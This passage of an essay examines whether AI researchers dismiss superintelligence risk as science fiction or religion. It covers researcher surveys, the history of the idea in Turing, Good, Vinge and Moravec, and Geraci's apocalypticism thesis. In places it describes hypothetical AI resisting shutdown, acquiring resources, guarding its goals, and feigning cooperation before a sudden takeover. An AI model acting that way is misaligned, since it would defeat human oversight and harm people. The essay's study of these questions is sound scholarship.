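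The "too far away" objection can at least be tested against events, and it did not hold up well for two researchers. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would require another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that did it. When Khatchadourian asked about the result, Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. Hinton said at a Royal Society meeting in 2015 that he did not expect AI before 2070, and ten years later he was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

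Jaron Lanier's objection can't be tested in that way. Lanier, then a Microsoft researcher and a commentator on technology, told Khatchadourian that it was a mistake even to present the matter as a debate. He said it was really about religion, with "people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition" and dramatising their beliefs through an end-of-days scenario, and added that one does not want to criticise other people's religions. This is the dismissive reading in its purest form, because Lanier identifies no false premise and gives a reason for not looking for one. He could have cited Bostrom's Alcor membership as evidence about Bostrom's motives, but it would have been little evidence about Russell's.

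Lanier was also an unusual representative of the field, because he considers AI itself a fiction, not only superintelligence. Commonweal quotes him as saying that AI is a story computer scientists made up to get government grants, and that it has become "a fiction that has overtaken its authors". Etzioni, who ran an AI institute, almost certainly disagreed.

### What surveys of AI researchers measured

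In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, puts the figure at roughly 40%. A share this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone in the field considers the danger a fantasy.

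But the answers in that survey depended heavily on framing. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. An estimate that moves 69 years with a change of wording is not firm, and an estimated 10% chance of extinction may be no firmer. Asking for a percentage also puts the idea of extinction in front of people who might never have raised it, and they can give a number with almost no thought.

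A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking an open-ended question. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, appearing in 3.4% of answers, below hype at 5.1%.

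The 3.4% excludes three closely related categories: keeping AI aligned and under control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all four gives 10.4%, though the true share may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. More importantly, the question covered only people's greatest worry, so the risk's rank of sixteenth does not show that researchers consider it fiction. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction this century may still be more worried about fraud that is happening now.

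Some respondents came close to calling the argument fiction. One was worried about how people were already using much stupider systems, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue like HAL 9000 or Skynet (the malign computer network in the *Terminator* films). Another complained about people who overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Karanam presents these as examples of worry about malicious use and hype, and doesn't count how many respondents mentioned films.

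Field surveyed a smaller group in more detail. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded, rating their agreement with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others generally overstated the catastrophic risks. In the other, people saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

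These clusters are correlations between answers, and many people did not fit either one. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both, which is a coherent position that neither dismisses the risks nor treats them as a matter of faith.

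Field also tested whether people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue some of the same subgoals. Suppose one machine's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to make paperclips. Neither can succeed if someone switches it off, and both could do more with extra computers and money. So each has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, even though nobody gave it those goals. Much of the argument that such machines are dangerous depends on this step, because it explains how a machine without malice could still come into conflict with people.

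Of those surveyed, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Field's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, but this is too low because some of the others recognised the name. The survey was small, and only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied. Those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

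None of these three surveys asked whether people regard the argument as science fiction or as religion. The written comments that Field collected come closest. When he asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert mentioned the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another, asked what was wrong with a passage about AI, saw no evidence in it, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A third thought the reasoning resembled Kurzweil's. Other comments made technical points, such as that current methods do not lead to general AI or that language models have no motivations of their own. Field published only a selection of the comments, so they show that some experts read the argument as fiction, but not how many.

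### Boundary work and the AI winters

Researchers had technical objections available, and the history of their profession suggests one reason they still invoked Frankenstein. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for efforts by members of a field to separate real science from what they regard as non-science. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who contrasted science with religion on some occasions and with practical mechanics on others, depending on which was the rival at the time. Gieryn argued that scientists draw these lines partly to protect their authority, money and independence.

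The four men who proposed the Dartmouth project in 1955 thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer towards machines that use language, form abstractions "and improve themselves". In 1957 Herbert Simon, who attended, said that machines would match human intelligence "in a visible future". Then programs that did well in the laboratory proved useless in everyday situations, and the field entered the first of several "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. Khatchadourian quotes Bostrom's remark that among academics and their funders "A.I." became "an unwanted epithet". Researchers broke the problem into pieces such as vision and speech, and questions about what would happen if the whole project succeeded came to seem distant or even silly. By 2009 the profession associated self-improving machines with futurists and novelists.

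Several details fit the explanation. The AAAI panel contrasted scientists' comfort with non-experts' urgency and wanted to educate people outside the field. Selman recalled that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that researchers found them too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. The boundary also moved when the outsiders gained standing. By 2015 the people warning about AI included the astronomer Martin Rees, and Elon Musk had pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research. Khatchadourian writes that researchers applied for Musk's money "rather than mock him".

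The same facts fit a simpler explanation than a wish to protect the field's reputation. Anyone who had lived through an AI winter had seen confident predictions fail, and could reasonably expect the next one to fail too. The change of mood around 2014 doesn't show which explanation is right, because the prestige, the money and the technical progress all arrived within a few years of each other. Selman gave the progress as the main reason for the change, and so did Mitchell, who had been at Asilomar. Mitchell told Khatchadourian that he no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew.

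The researchers named here who dismissed the argument also didn't cite the AI winters as their reason, though people rarely say that they are defending their status. Boundary work plausibly explains their tone, especially words like "Frankenstein", but it doesn't explain their scepticism well. They had reasonable grounds for doubt, since AI systems at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door.

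### Do researchers dismiss the argument because they don't know it?

Field favours the other explanation, unfamiliarity. In his data, people who knew more AI safety vocabulary were less likely to see AI as a mere tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with "instrumental convergence", 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

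The correlations are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who find a subject silly are less likely to read about it than people who find it frightening. The unfamiliarity is not especially remarkable either, since 41% of the same experts knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. Some respondents evidently had the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AIs.

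Field's survey also included an experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents a short passage to read and asked about their beliefs before and after. One group read Russell on the alignment problem, another read an old warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third read a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. A comparison group read a Wired article on AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the first three groups should have become more concerned, but their views moved only slightly, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

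The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Still, it provides no evidence that explaining the argument to sceptics would persuade them. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four. Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, likewise found that machine learning researchers preferred material by other machine learning researchers, with more technical content and less philosophy.

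That preference suggests that the argument sounds like fiction to researchers because of how they think about risk, which has little to do with status or ignorance. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes two approaches to risk. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Philosophers consider the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current system could carry out. Good and Chalmers argued in the second way. To someone trained in the first, an argument about a machine that nobody has built, with no data and no working example, resembles a story, however careful its premises are. This would explain why researchers' attitudes shifted when the systems changed, even though the argument had stayed much the same since 1965.

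### Laboratory staff who hold the view in earnest

By 2026 some of the people who took the danger most seriously were building the systems themselves. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Good had also described a machine that improves itself, but Coxon was writing about his employer's plans.

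People often suspect that such warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) mentions this suspicion and notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon said that it was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the worry about sounding like a crank, which kept academics away from the subject for years, still influenced people inside the laboratories. His own financial motive was small. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, and none of his shares would have vested until six.

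Departing staff had issued warnings before, but when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, people who still worked there publicly supported the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who heads work on scalable oversight at the company, also publicly agreed with Coxon (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

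Hubinger's reading is hard to call dismissive or devotional. He gave a probability, admitted a failing on his own side, and later said he considered current models a low risk compared with future ones that could improve themselves. His figure would not have looked extreme among the answers that AI Impacts collected in 2023, although he was speaking of a single decade. None of this makes the figure right. Believers in failed prophecies have also been sincere, and his figure was a personal estimate that he did not derive from anything. People who already fear superintelligence are also more likely to take jobs in alignment.

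Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was also too broad. He himself said that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks, though fewer than twenty people from industry responded. The earnest view is common in some teams at some companies, but the surveys provide no evidence that most AI engineers share it.

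Outsiders have reason to doubt that anyone believes the argument, because people do not usually keep building something they expect might kill them. Coxon addressed this objection, writing that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence first despite the risk. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and left, while Hubinger stayed. The computer scientist Cal Newport had heard similar claims before, including one in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Newport found the replies from serving staff more shocking than the resignation. In his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he interprets their words harshly but literally as a threat.

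## How much does the idea owe to science fiction?

Researchers who call the argument science fiction are partly right about its history. A novelist wrote about machines overtaking people decades before Turing or Good did, and several people who developed the argument read science fiction, wrote it or advised film-makers. But novelists and directors also took ideas from scientists, and it is often hard to tell who borrowed from whom.

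### Turing and Butler

Turing gave his 1951 warning about more intelligent machines in one of two BBC talks that year. In the other, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

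Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a remote country whose people got rid of their more recent machines because they feared what machines might evolve into. Butler had published an earlier version of the argument in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. According to Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, Butler was pointing out a difficulty he saw in Darwin's theory. If living things had developed from lifeless matter, then machines might also become complicated enough to count as living, and people were doing their best to make them that complicated. Turing took this argument from the novel, and it was the part least like fiction, since Butler could make it without characters or a plot.

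The debt is well documented. Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence lists the chapters on machines from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in its bibliography. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and that it "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". Even if it did, that would explain why Turing took up the question, not how he answered it. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the experimenter's changes to the machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter can use intelligence to choose which changes to try.

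Turing's seriousness is harder to judge. He told his listeners that pigs or rats might also overtake humanity one day, and that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. Gonçalves reads such remarks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who wanted to keep their power, and complains that later writers have either treated them as polite humour or turned Turing into a Frankenstein. The satirical reading is an interpretation, but it fits Turing's statement that he was describing "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". Still, his jokes and his reference to a satirical novel gave listeners an easy excuse not to believe the forecast.

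### Good and HAL

Good was more open about fiction. Just after his proviso that the machine be docile, he remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. His next sentence, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, was "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." "This point" could refer to the intelligence explosion or to the problem of control. Either way, Good credited novelists with noticing it but didn't offer their stories as evidence. Vinge, himself a novelist, left out both sentences when he quoted the passage in 1993.

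Good then became a consultant to Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, the most famous film about a dangerous computer, before moving to the United States in 1967. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces a memo from September 1965, during early production, in which Kubrick said he badly needed "a mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, also advised on the film, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000*.

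According to an article from the archives of Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". That may overstate Good's influence on the film, since Kubrick had asked for help with jargon and HAL never designs a better machine. But the film can't have given Good the argument. He had already described the intelligence explosion in 1959, according to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk, and audiences first saw HAL in 1968.

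### Vinge, Moravec and the magazines

Vinge owed more to fiction than Turing or Good did. In 1966 the science fiction magazine Analog printed his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence. When he tried to sell a story about a human enhanced in the same way, the editor John W. Campbell turned it down, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't easily invent the thoughts of a character far more intelligent than the author.

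Vinge later made a similar claim about the real future, saying it would become unknowable once the creative impetus no longer came from people. He recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his 1983 article in Omni, where he wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers". The idea was partly a complaint about how hard it had become to write science fiction. To set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, he said, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress down.

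By the time of his 1993 essay, Vinge was arguing as a computer scientist too, but nine of the thirty sources he lists are works of fiction, including two of his own. His argument depends little on most of them. He takes the idea of a runaway from Good and bases his dates largely on the growth of computing power. He comes closest to using fiction as evidence when he discusses speed. He says that developments once expected in a million years will probably happen in the next century, and then refers to Greg Bear's "Blood Music", in which the major changes take a few hours. Bear could choose any speed that suited the story, so the reference helps readers imagine a sudden change but isn't evidence that one will happen.

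The roboticist Hans Moravec published a technical argument in the science fiction magazine Analog. His article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976; revised 1978) discusses octopuses, crows and the speed of the PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole image of a million pixels. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow to match human vision by a factor of 1.6 million (10,000 × 160). He reduced this to roughly 100,000 because a computer might not have to apply every operation to the whole image.

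Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, which was far too optimistic. He also described programs that would help write better programs, "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". This is close to Good's idea, and Moravec, like Good, presented it without characters or plot. A reader who dismissed the article because it appeared in Analog would have missed a calculation that anyone could check.

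The article is also an early proposal for mind uploading. Prisco (2010), in *First mind uploading proposal, 1971*, credits the first to George M. Martin, who suggested that future computers might read out the information stored in frozen brains. After that, scientists and novelists borrowed from each other. Moravec credited Vinge's novella *True Names* with a particularly gentle way of moving a mind into a computer, and Vinge cited Moravec's estimates of computing power. In 1993 Moravec and the novelist Frederik Pohl co-wrote *Souls in Silicon*, an article for *Omni*.

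Novelists then spread these ideas to people who had never seen the essays. In Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), people back up their minds and return in new bodies after they die. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through a singularity. Doctorow and Stross later wrote a comic novel together, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Anyone who read these books before reading Bostrom could reasonably think he had taken his subject from them.

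But writers can write about an idea without recommending it or even believing it. Stross told Nautilus that plausible science fiction is "more often intended as a horrible cautionary warning than as a desirable destination". Some people in the genre had tired of the singularity much earlier. In 1994 a writer in the magazine Science Fiction Eye described excited talk about it as the symptom of an illness.

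### What AI researchers read

The literary scholars Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard looked for fiction's influence on AI researchers more systematically. For their pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, they interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found that literature played a role in six areas: the focus of research, career choice, the formation of communities, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and imagining what society might become.

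The examples are mostly modest. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) describes a researcher in network technology whose team read William Gibson's *Neuromancer* when it came out. The novel made them think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. Another researcher had wanted to work in cognitive robotics because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A third, who worked on computers that deal with emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. One research centre had named communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

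Scientists have very rarely taken a specific invention from a story. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to the magazine Wireless World, although people often say he invented it in a story. A better example is Clarke's fictional space elevator, which led Minsky to spend six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying to design one, without success.

Twenty people in one country are too few to represent a profession, and people who know that an interview is about what they read may overstate how much their reading influenced them. The study also didn't cover where the argument about superintelligence came from. It does suggest that fiction brings some people into AI and supplies pictures of the future more often than technical ideas.

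The interviews also suggest another reason why researchers say "science fiction" so readily. Many of those interviewed had to address *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* when explaining their work to the public, sometimes to say that such stories in no way represented the science. Researchers who have spent years correcting people about *The Terminator* could easily give the same answer to Good's argument, even though it is a different claim.

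### Did fiction revive the idea?

Wilks made the stronger claim that science fiction partly motivated the revival of the idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He called the book "much more akin to science fiction" than to philosophy or computer science, and attributed its style partly to "a boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi". He conceded that Bostrom mentions no science fiction when describing how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but found it hard not to see HAL behind the description. HAL is the only machine of its kind, is good at everything, and has a fixed goal that its human passengers do not know about.

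A resemblance like this is weak evidence of motive. Bostrom said he disliked science fiction. People can be wrong about what influences them, but Wilks offers little evidence against Bostrom's claim besides the resemblance and the style. The resemblance could also come from Good, who influenced Bostrom and advised Kubrick.

Wilks also seems to attribute ideas from the film to the book. He objects that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligence should be hostile to humans, but the machine Bostrom describes is indifferent to them. Wilks is also wrong that Bostrom never says why such a machine would keep its goals fixed. Bostrom argues that a machine with the goal of making paperclips can predict that it will make fewer if that goal changes, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Real systems may not reason like this, but the argument does not come from a film.

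Some of Wilks's other objections are better. He asks why there would be only one superintelligence, and why several would not cooperate. He also recommends checking whether the writer of a frightening article has hands-on experience of AI, because writers without it may predict no better than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne. That counts somewhat against Bostrom, but it doesn't apply to Turing, who helped to invent the computer and also expected machines to take control.

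Wilks's claim is more convincing about the people who kept the idea alive before 2014 than about Bostrom's book. While academics stayed away, one of the idea's main advocates was Vinge, who wrote novels, and fiction probably helped it find an audience on the internet forums where enthusiasts met. On their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since discussed the related question of how science fiction influenced AI's boosters. Even if fiction had this influence, that alone would not settle whether the argument is discredited.

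### The film and the argument, feature by feature

People most often mention the film *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network turns on humanity and fights the survivors with armed robots. The film's plot differs from the philosophers' scenario in at least four ways.

| Feature | Typical film takeover | Philosophers' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred, resentment or fear of humans | Indifference, in pursuit of a badly specified goal |
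| Body | Robots, often shaped like people | Software, acting through whatever it can control |
| Conflict | A long war | A quick loss, perhaps without warning |
| Outcome | Humans usually win | Humans lose for good |

The differences in the left-hand column mostly come from what makes a film enjoyable. An audience can hate a villain more easily than a mistake in a specification, it can see a robot but not a program, and a war lasts long enough for heroes to act. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving".

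The philosophers' column also has weak points. In the passage that Wilks quotes, Bostrom's machine cooperates while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. This requires the machine to become much stronger than its opponents before they notice, which is plausible after a fast intelligence explosion but much less so after a slow one. If progress were gradual, there might be a long struggle after all, or several machines with different goals. The claim about indifference is more secure because it doesn't depend on how fast the machine improves.

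Some science fiction is closer to the argument than *The Terminator* is. HAL is software and kills the crew to protect its mission, not out of hatred, although an astronaut manages to disconnect it. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer told to prevent war takes over the world to do so, and the humans fail to stop it. The closest match may be Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots built to keep people from harm end up forbidding them to do anything risky or interesting. Williamson described a badly specified goal long before Bostrom did. Defenders who say the argument is nothing like science fiction are overlooking stories like these.

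### Two warnings about reasoning from stories

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both warned about using stories to judge the future. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom supposed that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels. If so, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story, because those feel familiar. He called this "good-story bias". Few people would enjoy a film in which humanity goes extinct with no warning and no successor, but Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots. He recommended giving more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones. He noted that this might increase a person's estimate of the total risk of extinction, since many extinction scenarios are boring.

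Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* describes a related mistake, treating a story as if it had happened. When he brought up advanced AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They argued from these stories as they might from history, even though they didn't believe the stories were prophecies. Historical records of revolts are evidence of how often people revolt, but films about robot revolts show only what screenwriters chose to write. Yudkowsky added that a forecaster can spread probability over many possible outcomes, whereas a storyteller has to pick one and fill in the details.

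Each detail makes a story less probable, even if it also makes the story more vivid. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence. If that happens, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the machine will use humanoid robots to fight them. If it does, she gives a 10% chance that the war lasts for years, and if it lasts that long, a 20% chance that humans win. The film's plot requires all four events, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but with any others below 100%, each added detail would still lower the probability.

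This person could make two mistakes. She could find the film gripping and give its whole plot the 10% chance that belongs to any loss of control, which is a thousand times too high. Or she could correctly judge that the plot is absurd and conclude that people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control, which is a thousand times too low. The second mistake is easier to miss because it feels like scepticism, but the absurd plot is a reason to doubt only that particular story.

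Someone can also reject the obviously silly parts of a film, such as the time travel and the metal skeletons, and still assume without noticing that the machines would announce themselves and that people would have time to fight back. That assumption matters for deciding whether researchers can safely wait for a warning before they act.

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky measured the size of these effects. A Hungarian literature review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects on lay people are complex and depend heavily on context. The two warnings are therefore more useful for checking one's own reasoning than for explaining away someone else's.

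The philosophers' scenarios also make good stories. A machine that pretends to cooperate and then strikes is a plot twist, and a universe full of paperclips is odd enough to be memorable. By Bostrom's own rule, readers should consider a sudden betrayal somewhat less likely and look harder at duller possibilities. Wilks quotes the policy researcher Edward Geist on one of these. Geist argued that AI doesn't need to be smarter than humans to threaten their survival, because it could make the technologies behind older threats, such as nuclear war, "faster, cheaper, and more deadly".

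## Why do scholars of religion see an apocalyptic pattern?

Some scholars of religion trace talk of superintelligence to texts far older than Butler's *Erewhon*. They see it as a case of apocalypticism, the belief in an imminent, total transformation that ends a corrupt world and opens a perfect one. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, makes the best-known version of this claim in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He also uses the title as a name for a group of popular science books that promise people a future as immortal minds inside machines.

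### Geraci's comparison

According to Geraci, early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism had three main features: believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies fit to live in it. His ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. Their writers thought that God would soon defeat the evil powers that made good people suffer. They believed that sin had tainted human beings, so people would need glorious, angelic bodies to enter the new kingdom. They saw all of this as a divine plan that nobody could prevent.

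In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) matched these features to passages in four main books: Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

He starts with alienation. The ancient writers divided the world between good and evil, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil divide it between mind and body, and think the body holds the mind back. In their view, people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and no creature made of protein will ever think as well as a machine. Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of death.

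The new kingdom is a universe of computation. Moravec expected machine minds to spread through space in a "Mind Fire", leaving "a subtler world" behind them, and Kurzweil wrote of the universe waking up. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) add that the new kingdom comes in two stages. Many Christians likewise expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces it with the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's version, robots first give people a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and machines later replace biological life.

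Uploading is the counterpart of the purified bodies. Uploaded minds would live in robots at first and later without physical bodies, because in a virtual environment, Kurzweil wrote, "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. They thought a person is a pattern in a brain, not a particular body, so an accurate enough copy would be as good as the original.

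Like the ancient writers, Moravec and Kurzweil considered the change inevitable, but they expected evolution and technological progress, rather than God, to bring it about. Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially, and predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045.

The dislike of forgetting and dying is a weaker match, because people can feel it without any influence from the Book of Revelation, and the ancient writers blamed their suffering on wicked powers rather than slow nerve cells. The resurrection of the dead is a stronger match, because a forecast about computers doesn't require it. The claim of inevitability is also a stronger match, because it goes well beyond what a chart of computer speeds can support.

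Kurzweil was open about the resemblance to religion. He called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion, and Geraci complains that commentators overlook this openness. Kurzweil also said that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly. In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, the scholar of religion Krüger (2021) credits the philosopher Diane Proudfoot with noticing that Anselm of Canterbury said much the same in the eleventh century about the light in which God dwells.

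Geraci thinks the belief in mind uploading and transcendent machines both resembles and results from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, which still pervades Western culture. But he concedes that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted the wish to upload minds.

### Japan, Carnegie Mellon and the hobbyists

Geraci compares the West with Japan to test whether religion makes a difference. Followers of Shinto, Japan's indigenous tradition, find a spiritual power called *kami* in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals when a factory installed them. The roboticist Minoru Asada said that Japanese people think everything has a soul, so they can see a machine as a friend or partner. Another roboticist, Masahiro Mori, believed that everything has the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha, and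 wrote that robots have it too. But he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. None of these people expected to escape the body or the world.

The comparison supports the claim that religion affects how people welcome robots. It is less helpful about superintelligence, since welding robots are not superintelligent and Japan differs from the United States in much besides religion. Geraci himself called for far more data. An excerpt from his later book on India and the United States, published by ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, still traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. It also connects American anxieties to the conflict with the Soviet Union, so politics may have contributed to the pattern as well as scripture. Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised Geraci for leaving out the history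 and politics of race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson published the critique in their symposium.

Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's ideas. Older staff often knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*, while quite a few graduate students had come across the ideas in science fiction. Geraci concluded that the apocalyptic imagination permeates many robotics communities but "maintains a low profile". A simpler conclusion is that most of these people didn't care much about such ideas. Geraci agrees that their work doesn't depend on them, since faith in uploading doesn't help anyone build a firefighting robot.

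Geraci's survey found that 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. He promoted the survey through the website robots.net and elsewhere, so respondents selected themselves, and people who like such books may have been more likely to answer. He reports the percentage without the number of respondents. The survey is reasonable evidence that robot enthusiasts knew these ideas, but it doesn't show how many accepted them. It shows even less about professional researchers, because the respondents were mainly hobbyists.

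Geraci's most dramatic evidence of influence was Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA site in California with money from Google. It received more than 1,200 applications for 40 places on its first graduate programme. But Krüger says that it is not really a university, because it has no curriculum, degrees or research facilities and mainly offers marketing and networking events. Some people may therefore have applied more to make contacts than because they hoped for immortality.

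### Singler at a conference and on a forum

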